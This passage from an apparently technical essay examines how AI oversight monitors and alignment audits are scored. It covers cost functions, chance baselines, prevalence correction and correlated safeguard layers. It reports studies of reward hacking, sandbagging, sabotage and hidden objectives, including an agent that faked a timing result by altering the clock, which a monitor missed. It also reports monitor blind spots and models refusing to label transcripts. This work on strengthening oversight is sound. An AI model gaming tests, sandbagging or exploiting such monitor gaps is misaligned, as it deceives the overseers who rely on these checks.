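Normalized cost has long been standard in speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests such systems. According to *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), NIST has used a detection cost function as its main criterion since 1997, with a prevalence that needn't match the test data. NIST (2016) divides this cost by the best cost achievable "without processing the input data", as in the formula above.

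In its 2016 test, NIST gave misses and false alarms equal costs and averaged the results for two assumed prevalences, 1% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, the normalized cost is the miss rate plus 199 times the false-alarm rate, so a system that wrongly accepted 0.5% of other speakers would score about as badly as one that rejected everybody. NIST has changed these prevalences over time, and *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used 1% and 5%. Changing the assumed prevalence has the same effect on rankings as changing the costs because, as *t-DCF* (2018) notes, prevalence and the two costs combine into a single number, the effective prior.

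NIST calculates the cost twice, once at a threshold fixed in advance by the assumed costs and prevalence, and once at the best threshold in hindsight. The difference is the added cost of a badly set threshold. AI oversight experiments could report both figures, which would show whether a monitor fails because it can't recognize bad transcripts or because its threshold is wrong.

In medicine, Vickers and Elkin proposed a similar measure, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis*, in 2006. They start from the threshold probability t, the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. A patient who would accept treatment at a 10% risk in effect considers one missed disease as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. In the terms used here,

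net benefit = π × h − (1 − π) × f × t / (1 − t)

where t / (1 − t) equals C_alarm / C_miss. The unit is bad cases caught, after a deduction for false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 transcripts for the two hypothetical monitors.

| | 1 in 100 bad | 1 in 100,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 901 | −99 |
| Monitor A | 945 | −4.05 |
| Monitor B | 700 | 0.50 |

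Net benefit ranks the policies in the same order as expected cost and has a more concrete unit. Ferrer prefers normalized cost because a value of 1 always means that a system is no better than ignoring the evidence. With net benefit, the reader needs the rows for both blanket policies to see that B's 700 is a bad result.

### Ferrer's case for expected cost

Ferrer argues that expected cost should replace F1, the Matthews correlation and most other measures of yes-or-no decisions, because it makes the costs and prevalence explicit. Expected cost also works with more than two possible decisions. A doctor reading a scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests, and each decision has its own cost for each condition the patient might have. An overseer's abstention can likewise be treated as another decision with its own costs.

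One of Ferrer's examples concerns F1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and a monitor catches 90 of them but raises 90 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.64, compared with 0.18 for flagging everything. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, its 100 errors are as bad as the 100 misses from flagging nothing, so its normalized cost is 1. F1 makes the monitor look useful because it favors systems that flag more. Anyone who thinks misses are worse can assign them a higher cost. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the monitor's normalized cost is 0.55.

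The case against the Matthews correlation is weaker. Ferrer compares systems that each make 450 errors on 500 good and 500 bad cases. A system that splits its errors evenly between misses and false alarms has a correlation of 0.10, and one with 450 misses and no false alarms has 0.23. Ferrer considers the difference arbitrary, but all 50 of the second system's flags are correct, which is valuable to anyone who acts on them. Ferrer concedes that such a system could probably make fewer errors with a better threshold. Expected cost measures the decisions a system made, which don't always reflect how much information its scores contain.

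*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) proposes a different normalization, a weighted accuracy between 0 and 1 that ranks systems by total cost. A scale like this can again obscure how well guessing would score. If each transcript is weighted by the cost of misclassifying it and 1 transcript in 100,000 is bad, Monitor A has a weighted accuracy of 95%, while a monitor that never flags anything scores 99%.

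### From costs to a threshold

Costs also determine where to set the threshold. If a monitor reports a reliable probability that a transcript is bad, the cheapest policy is to flag the transcript whenever that probability exceeds

C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a reviewer should read any transcript with more than about a 0.1% chance of misconduct. This includes a transcript that is 99.5% likely to be innocent, since its chance of misconduct is 0.5%.

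The probability has to reflect the prevalence in real use, and a monitor tuned on a balanced test set will usually give too high a probability. The rule can also be stated using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the transcript were bad than if it were good. The monitor should flag a transcript if this ratio is greater than 1/w. If 1 transcript in 100 is bad, 1/w is about 0.1, so the monitor should flag even a transcript that looks rather innocent. If 1 in 100,000 is bad, the evidence has to be about 100 times more probable from a bad transcript than from a good one to justify a flag. Monitors A and B could therefore be the same monitor with two different thresholds, each suited to a different prevalence.

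### METR's labeled transcripts

METR needed transcripts with trustworthy labels to find out how reliable its own monitors are, so it released MALT (METR, 2025), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 AI models work on software and research tasks.

| Kind of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
| Giving up early, unprompted | 32 |
| Reasoning about the nature of the task, unprompted | 15 |
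| Other behavior, such as hardcoded solutions, unprompted | 34 |
| Prompted sandbagging, sabotage or refusal | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, unchecked | 8,229 |

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting or ignoring the rules of a task, and sandbagging means deliberately performing badly. The numbers don't add up exactly because a transcript can have several labels. METR found the reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from AI classifiers. People then checked every case. METR found no severe sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model edit the instructions out of Claude's reasoning.

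METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign labels are wrong. If about 490 of the presumed benign transcripts contain bad behavior, a perfect monitor could appear to have a false-alarm rate of almost 6% on that set, which is above the 5% limit METR used. METR avoided this problem by testing monitors only on transcripts that people had checked.

The monitors gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10. The best ones reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly what its researchers could review during an evaluation. The 87% figure has a margin of error of six or seven points because it is based on only 103 cases of reward hacking.

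Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose reward hacking occurs in about 2% of transcripts, the rate Zhang found for severe cases of each of two other behaviors in real coding sessions. The 87% monitor would then beat both reading every transcript and reading none if a miss were between about 3 and 360 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were worse than that, reading every transcript would be better, where feasible.

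Some failures can't be fixed by changing the threshold. An agent asked to make a program faster instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, a threshold low enough to catch this case would flag every transcript. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. With so few useful thresholds, a team may be unable to make its operating point slightly stricter or more lenient.

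METR thinks better prompts would fix many of these failures. It used one prompt for all the monitors and suspects that this is why the Claude models did poorly. But it warns that the tests may overestimate how well monitors work, because its prompted sandbagging was often obvious and real sandbagging might leave no trace in a single transcript. The reward hacking examples could also inflate the results, since searching for keywords and odd scores tends to find the more blatant cases.

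### The rerun with newer models

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Newer models may not explain the improvement on reward hacking. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary from OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, and METR's best hit rate was 87%. The two studies may have used different transcripts, since METR publicly released only about two thirds of MALT. Sandbagging hit rates, which ranged from 71% to 81% in the summary, hardly changed.

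Hall and Thompson also wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. They suspect a different prompt would have persuaded the models, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how well these models could detect misbehavior. They do show that a developer can't assume a newer model will agree to label transcripts when it is swapped into an existing monitoring system.

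The more serious problem is the number of false alarms, which the OpenTools summary puts at 3,000 for every 2,000 real catches. With a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this ratio would occur if a little over 3% of transcripts were bad.

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on the total number of false alarms. For the 1,300 transcripts in METR's investigation of the agent swarm, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean at most 65 false alarms. At the same rate, a company that monitored a million mostly innocent transcripts a day would get almost 50,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehavior, but could be very useful for estimating how common it is.

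### Who sets the costs

Someone has to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, and people will disagree. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that in medicine this ratio is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. In AI oversight, the developer pays for reviewers' time, while much of the harm from a miss may fall on customers or the public. A developer that sets the error costs alone therefore has a reason to set C_miss too low. NIST avoids this kind of conflict by publishing the error costs and prevalences it will use before anyone submits results, and an outside body could do the same for monitors.

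Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even when nobody states the costs. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* similarly argues that a model predicting cancer risk can't help patients decide on a biopsy if nobody knows whether a 40% risk is high enough to justify one. The guide adds that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold, because finding the disease then does more good. Likewise, C_miss is lower if a monitor flags the behavior after the damage is done, because catching it then can only help prevent a repeat.

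When people can't agree on the costs, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends showing the results for a range of reasonable values. The table does this for Monitors A and B, assuming that 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad.

| A miss is as bad as | Normalized cost of A | Normalized cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.55 | 0.32 |
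| 10,000 false alarms | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 0.55 | 3.0 |

A is the better choice if a miss is as bad as more than about 1,900 false alarms. Otherwise, B is better. People who disagree about whether the figure is 5,000 or 50,000 can therefore still agree to use A. If their estimates fall on both sides of 1,900, they need to settle which side is right before choosing a monitor, or look for one that does well in both cases.

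A single value of C_miss also treats all bad transcripts as equally harmful. Suppose 1 transcript in 100 contains minor rule-breaking, where a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, and 1 in 100,000 contains serious sabotage, where a miss is as bad as a million. A monitor that catches 95% of the minor cases and half of the serious ones has an overall hit rate of about 95%, but it prevents only about half of the total harm. Calculating the harm from misses separately for each level of severity and adding the results fixes this, but it requires a hit rate for the serious cases. MALT can't provide that rate for sandbagging because METR found no unprompted severe examples.

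## Chance success in open-ended audits

An open-ended audit ends with a written description of a flaw rather than a choice from a fixed set of answers, so researchers have to measure how well guessing would score. For a monitor that either flags or passes each transcript, they can easily calculate it.

The hypothetical audit team named the hidden flaw in 8 of 10 models. The success rate expected by chance depends on how many guesses the team had, how strict its grader was, and whether the flaws were so typical of AI models that the team could have named them without examining the models.

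### How a guess can succeed

Suppose a grader would accept any single uninformed guess with probability g. If guesses succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of m guesses succeeds is

1 − (1 − g)^m

If each guess has a 3% chance of success (g = 3%), the chance that at least one of ten guesses succeeds is 26%. AuditBench allowed investigators ten guesses, and its instructions encouraged them to use nearly all ten if they had the evidence.

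The value of g depends on the grader. One AuditBench model subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests. "The model has political biases" describes it correctly, but it also fits another model that is skeptical of AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues told their AI grader to reject vague descriptions, and there is some evidence that it did. When investigators mistook one model's growing peppiness for sycophancy, the grader didn't give them credit.

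Guesses based on typical flaws are harder to guard against. AuditBench's 14 behaviors include flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, all of which an investigator might list without seeing the model. Each behavior appears in four of the 56 models, so submitting the same list for every model gains about 7 percentage points for each of these behaviors it includes. A list with these four would score 29%, not far below the 35.5% investigators scored by chatting with the models.

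Someone who knew all 14 behaviors could submit any ten and succeed in 71% of audits, while the best tool succeeded in 58.0%. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, presumably didn't know the list. But the list is now public, and a newer model might have learned it in training.

### An investigator with no access to the model

The most direct way to measure the chance floor is to give an investigator the same instructions and number of guesses but no access to the model. The floor is the share of that investigator's reports that the grader accepts.

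Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to test tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. They asked the tools simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline model saw the original text and the question but none of the internal activity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool and the baseline both averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the tool averaged 0.61 and the baseline 0.68. The tool's scores therefore gave no evidence that it revealed anything a model could not work out from the text alone.

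A no-access investigator can't quote suspicious transcripts. A grader who finds such quotations persuasive may grade its reports more strictly than those from investigators with access, which would make the measured floor too low.

### Sound models among the flawed ones

Researchers can also include models with no planted flaw and measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often investigators report a flaw in these models anyway. Developers need that rate because they don't know in advance whether a new model has a serious flaw. To measure it, investigators must be free to answer that nothing is wrong, whereas AuditBench told investigators in its instructions that there was a flaw to find.

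In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The team gave the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators. In the first phase, the investigators caught one of the two underperforming models but also flagged all three sound ones. If the audit had included only the underperforming models, its success rate would have been 50%. Including the sound models gives a false-positive rate of 100%, so informedness is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Taylor and colleagues warn that they had too few models and investigators for statistical guarantees.

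*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on an easier test. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. A researcher reviewing an automated agent's transcripts classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would do this 3% of the time. If the researcher knew there were three saboteurs, picking three models at random would do it 10% of the time. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

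The false-alarm rate depends on which benign models the researchers choose. The two benign models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues say that if they had behaved as well as the released version, auditors could have identified all three saboteur models from the scores alone.

Testing models without the planted flaw can also show that a test is detecting something else. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five controls to behave well regardless. They tried ten ways of provoking the misbehavior, and an AI judge reported it about equally often in the flawed models and the controls. Without the controls, each report would have looked like a successful detection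 of the flaw.

A reported flaw in a "sound" model may still be real. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models added made-up user replies to their own answers in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. They traced this to an error in the training data, fixed it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the fix, an investigator who reported this flaw would have been right but earned no credit, because it wasn't the planted one.

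### Reports graded against the wrong flaw

The easiest way to measure the chance baseline is to reuse existing audit reports. Researchers take the report on one model and ask the grader whether it describes the flaw planted in a second model. The investigator wasn't examining the second model, so a match is not evidence of skill at finding that model's flaw.

With ten models and ten different flaws, each report can be compared with nine wrong flaws, which gives 90 comparisons. If the grader accepts 18 of them, the floor is 20%. Correcting for guessing then turns the audit team's 80% into (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75. This floor reflects the number of guesses, the grader's leniency and the typical flaws, because it uses the real reports and the real grader.

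The average can hide large differences between flaws. All 18 accepted mismatches might come from two flaws, such as flattery and self-promotion, that every report mentioned. The floor would then be 100% for those two and 0% for the other eight. Success on those two would not be evidence of skill, so the team's score should depend only on the other eight.

Similar flaws can raise the floor even when the investigator hasn't guessed. For example, a report that correctly describes flattery might also pass as a description of deferring to users. Researchers can measure this effect by calculating the floor with and without pairs of similar flaws.

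A baseline from mismatched reports can also underestimate what a guesser could achieve, because real investigators follow the evidence and may drop obvious guesses. In AuditBench, the chat-only investigator identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 audits of models with that flaw. A guesser who always listed it would probably have succeeded in nearly all 64. It is therefore worth measuring the no-access floor too and using the higher of the two baselines.

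Kane and colleagues used mismatches between models and suspected behaviors to test a different auditing method. They trained each flawed model further on examples of a suspected behavior while allowing only 5% of its parameters to change. Four of the five models readily learned their own hidden behavior but not the others'. None of the five learned laziness well, including the model with that flaw. The method can help confirm a suspicion, but the investigator has to think of the behavior first.

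### What 8 out of 10 is worth

If the audit team knew that each model had one of ten equally likely flaws and was allowed three guesses per model, random guessing would succeed 30% of the time. An 80% success rate would then give a corrected score of (80 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.71. With one guess, the chance rate would be 10% and the corrected score 0.78. With five guesses, the chance rate would be 50% and the corrected score 0.60.

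The team was almost certainly not just guessing. A guesser with a 30% chance on each model would get at least 8 out of 10 right about once in 600 attempts. But ten models are too few to show how much better than guessing the team was. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which is suitable for small samples.

| Result | 95% interval | Corrected for a 30% floor |
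|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.59 to 0.81 |

These intervals treat the floor as known exactly, so a floor that researchers had to estimate would add more uncertainty.

Comparisons between small audits are even weaker evidence. Suppose a team succeeds on 5 of 10 models without a new tool and on 8 of 10 similar models with it. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about one time in six.

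### Three auditing studies

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during RLHF, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

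A team would be unlikely to guess such an unusual objective, but a lenient grader might have accepted "the model is sycophantic". The game had no sound models, as Taylor and colleagues point out, and only one flawed model, so the teams' answers could not be graded against a different model's flaw. With 3 of 4 teams succeeding, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 95%, and it covers only how often other teams might solve this particular case. Differences between the teams' tools are also hard to separate from differences in their skill.

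Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which could start over as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a success rate of 13% for single investigations and 42% when another layer of the system combined the findings of many. Some of this increase could come from the extra attempts alone, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. The system would still have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, unless it could submit them all.

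Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success. But it used this same model while developing the agent, so the results may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

Two other Anthropic agents had different tasks. One built tests for a behavior that researchers had specified, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that distinguished models with the behavior from those without it. This result involves a comparison with sound models, but the agent didn't have to discover the flaw. The other agent looked for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors (95% interval 40% to 89%) by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Running it on sound models would show how many equally suspicious transcripts it produces when there is nothing to find.

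AuditBench has the best comparison between tools because the same investigator audited the same models with and without each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues use the chat-only investigator as their baseline. That investigator can learn a great deal by talking to the model, so its success rate doesn't show how often guessing alone would succeed.

| | Marks and colleagues | Anthropic's investigator | AuditBench |
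|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 1 | 1 | 56, with 14 behaviors |
| Success | 3 of 4 teams | 13%, or 42% with combined findings | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| No-access floor | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sound models | None | None reported | None reported |
| Mismatched grading | Impossible with one flaw | Impossible with one flaw | Possible, but not reported |
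| Tools compared with doing without them | Only between teams | Yes, for this one model | Yes, on all models |

Sheshadri and colleagues could measure the mismatched floor from their existing reports, without running more audits. They ran the chat-only investigator 16 times on each of the 56 models, which produced 896 reports. Grading each report against the 13 other behaviors would take 11,648 comparisons.

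Until someone measures the chance floor, AuditBench's ranking of tools is more informative than its success rates. If the floor were 5% for every tool, the corrected scores would be 0.32 for chat alone and 0.56 for the best tool. At 20%, they would be 0.19 and 0.48. The best tool stays ahead either way, but we can't tell how much of the chat-only investigator's success came from chance.

Comparison with an investigator who lacks the tool can also show that the tool makes audits less successful. One tool was supposed to make the suspect model more honest, but it lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The model often confessed to flaws it didn't have, and investigators wasted time following them up.

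The best tool's gain, 22.5 points on average, also varied widely between models. Some models had learned their flaw from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool, which asks the model to continue a piece of text, succeeded in over 80% of audits of the models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The gain may therefore depend more on how researchers plant flaws than on how well the tool would find a naturally occurring one. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed the tools using six of the 14 behaviors.

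The large number of audits makes the results look more precise than they are. If all 896 chat-only audits were independent, the standard error of the 35.5% success rate would be 1.6 points. But they cover only 14 behaviors, and success varies widely between them. The chat-only investigator identified the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 audits but identified deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If success rates across behaviors have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error for a new set of 14 behaviors is about 9 points. Planting more behaviors would reduce that uncertainty far more than repeating audits of the same ones.

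## From reported success rates to a risk estimate

Audits, debates and monitoring tests all produce success rates, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how much harm is likely to get past the safeguards. METR suggests that measured monitor performance could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and of what kind. For a monitor, the calculation is

expected harm = N × π × (1 − coverage × hit rate × response rate) × harm per unstopped case

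N is the number of transcripts and π is the prevalence. The hit rate must be measured at the threshold in use. The response rate is the share of correct flags on which people recognize the problem and act in time. The formula includes it because a flag alone doesn't stop anything. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual sequence at AI companies, in which a monitor flags suspicious activity and human reviewers judge whether it is really concerning, then decide what to do.

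If the hypothetical monitor reads 90% of bad transcripts and flags 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 95% of the bad ones it flags, the safeguards stop 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of bad transcripts. The other 32% get through, compared with the 20% implied by the monitor's catch rate alone.

The false-alarm rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how many flags reviewers have to read, and estimating π from a monitor's flags requires it.

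### Scores that are not probabilities

Chance-corrected scores should not be used in this formula, because monitors with the same score can have different miss rates. The hypothetical monitor has an informedness of 0.75, but its miss rate is 20%, not 25%. A monitor that catches 95% of bad transcripts and flags 20% of good ones also has an informedness of 0.75, but its miss rate is only 5%.

The error grows when someone multiplies such scores along a chain of safeguards. Suppose two monitors like the first one read every transcript, make their errors independently, and send a transcript to reviewers if either flags it. Both miss a bad transcript 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.25 gives 6.25%, which isn't the probability of anything that happens to a transcript. (Informedness does multiply if the second overseer sees only the first one's verdict and passes it on with errors,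 but that is a way of losing information, not a second safeguard.)

Rescaled accuracy has the same problem. A debate judge who is right 80% of the time on two-option questions has a corrected score of 0.6. The judge gets two independent questions right 64% of the time, but squaring the corrected score gives 36%. Under the know-or-guess model, 36% is the chance that the judge knew both answers. It leaves out lucky guesses, even though a correct verdict prevents harm whether or not the judge was lucky.

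Kappa is worse still, because it changes with prevalence. It can also be negative, and two negative values would multiply to a positive one.

### Estimating prevalence from flags

In real use, nobody knows which transcripts are bad, but the developer does know what share the monitor flagged. That share consists of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = π × hit rate + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

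Collecting the terms with π gives

flagged share = π × (hit rate + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

The denominator is informedness. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it as the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is the familiar rescaling between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the false-alarm rate, which is the share the monitor would flag if every transcript were good, and the ceiling is the hit rate, which is the share it would flag if every transcript were bad.

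Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 80% flags 5.2% of transcripts.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 97% | 2.9% |
| 96% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 0.27% |
| 94% | −1.1% |

With a specificity of 95%, the estimated prevalence is 0.002 / 0.75 = 0.27%, so the raw flagged share is almost 20 times the true prevalence. With a specificity of 94%, the formula gives −0.008 / 0.74, a negative prevalence, which is impossible. The hit rate matters much less here. At a specificity of 95%, raising it from 60% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 0.36% to 0.24%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms dominate the error when violations are rare.

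Few tests measure specificity precisely enough to give a useful estimate of prevalence. If the monitor passed 95% of 900 good transcripts, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93.4% to 96.2%. The prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.8%.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that a negative estimate means the monitor flagged fewer transcripts than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. The assumed rate may be wrong, or the sample may be too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, it estimated the judge's specificity from only three labeled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

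Other researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. This gave a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as low as 1.1% or as high as 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the true share could be anything from zero to about 4.5%. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty well by redrawing the papers and both error rates 10,000 times. Without such an interval, a reported zero looks like evidence of safety even when the data are too imprecise to show it.

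### Using the correction with AI judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever an AI judge grades another model's answers. In the paper's simulations, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, contained it about 95% of the time with 200 human-labeled answers.

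The correction also removed most of the bias on real data for all six chatbots tested, with GPT-4.1-mini judging which of two chatbots people would prefer. The estimates were not very precise, with average confidence intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues also found that, for all seven AI judges tested on that benchmark, the human labels would have been more useful for estimating the answer directly than for calibrating the judge. Direct labeling has a particular advantage when bad cases are rare. According to their formula, if fewer than about one transcript in eight is bad, a developer would learn more about prevalence by labeling a random sample than by using the same number of labels to calibrate the hypothetical monitor, even if the monitor can read an unlimited number of transcripts.

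A third method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the share of bad cases in a labeled sample. It then adjusts for the difference between the monitor's flag rate on that sample and on the full set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with weak judges. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of bad cases differs between the labeled sample and deployment. It therefore suits a developer whose labeled sample was drawn at random from deployment. If the labeled set contains extra bad cases, the Rogan–Gladen correction is a better fit.

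The Rogan–Gladen correction allows prevalence to change but assumes the error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail badly when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an informedness of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by informedness, so a low value magnifies small errors. If bad cases are rare, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate moves the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points at an informedness of 0.75 and by about 10 points at 0.1.

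Fiedler therefore recommends measuring informedness separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. For monitoring, this means remeasuring the error rates whenever the developer changes the agent, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Tests with no misses

A monitor may catch every bad transcript in a test, but its miss rate still isn't zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

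upper bound on m ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. A hundred tests without a miss give an upper bound of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. A single miss in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. For very small n, the exact formula is better. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher caught all three saboteur models, but this result was still compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

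Direct tests usually can't establish very low failure rates. Engels and colleagues cite the US limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. To show by testing alone that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, a team would need 30,000 independent attempts with no misses. A hundred transcripts that all vary the same five tricks may provide little more evidence than five independent tests, and with no misses in five tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 45%.

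The same reasoning helps when a monitor flags nothing in real use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checks commercial agents handling transactions and found that the judge recognized only about 20% of problem patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about prevalence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if the judge reliably caught 20% of bad cases, zero flags in 1,000 independent cases would put prevalence below about 1.5%. The paper's own figures don't allow this calculation, though, because the 20% was measured on patterns of errors and the flags on single turns of a conversation.

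### Layers that miss the same cases

Developers often plan to use several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If two layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of bad transcripts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a transcript with probability

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two oversight layers each miss 10% of the transcripts they should flag, both miss 1% of them when their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second layer catches only 45% of the transcripts that the first misses.

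| Each layer misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.1 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |

Correlation matters more for better monitors. At ρ = 0.5, assuming independence understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 5.5 for monitors that each miss 10%, and about 50 for monitors that each miss 1%.

There is some evidence that AI models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a chance-adjusted score called CAPA. Raw agreement would be misleading because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. CAPA corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa but defines agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give to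 each option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would.

If two independent models each get 80% of four-option questions right, with full confidence in every answer, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If two models with the same accuracy and confidence actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.42.

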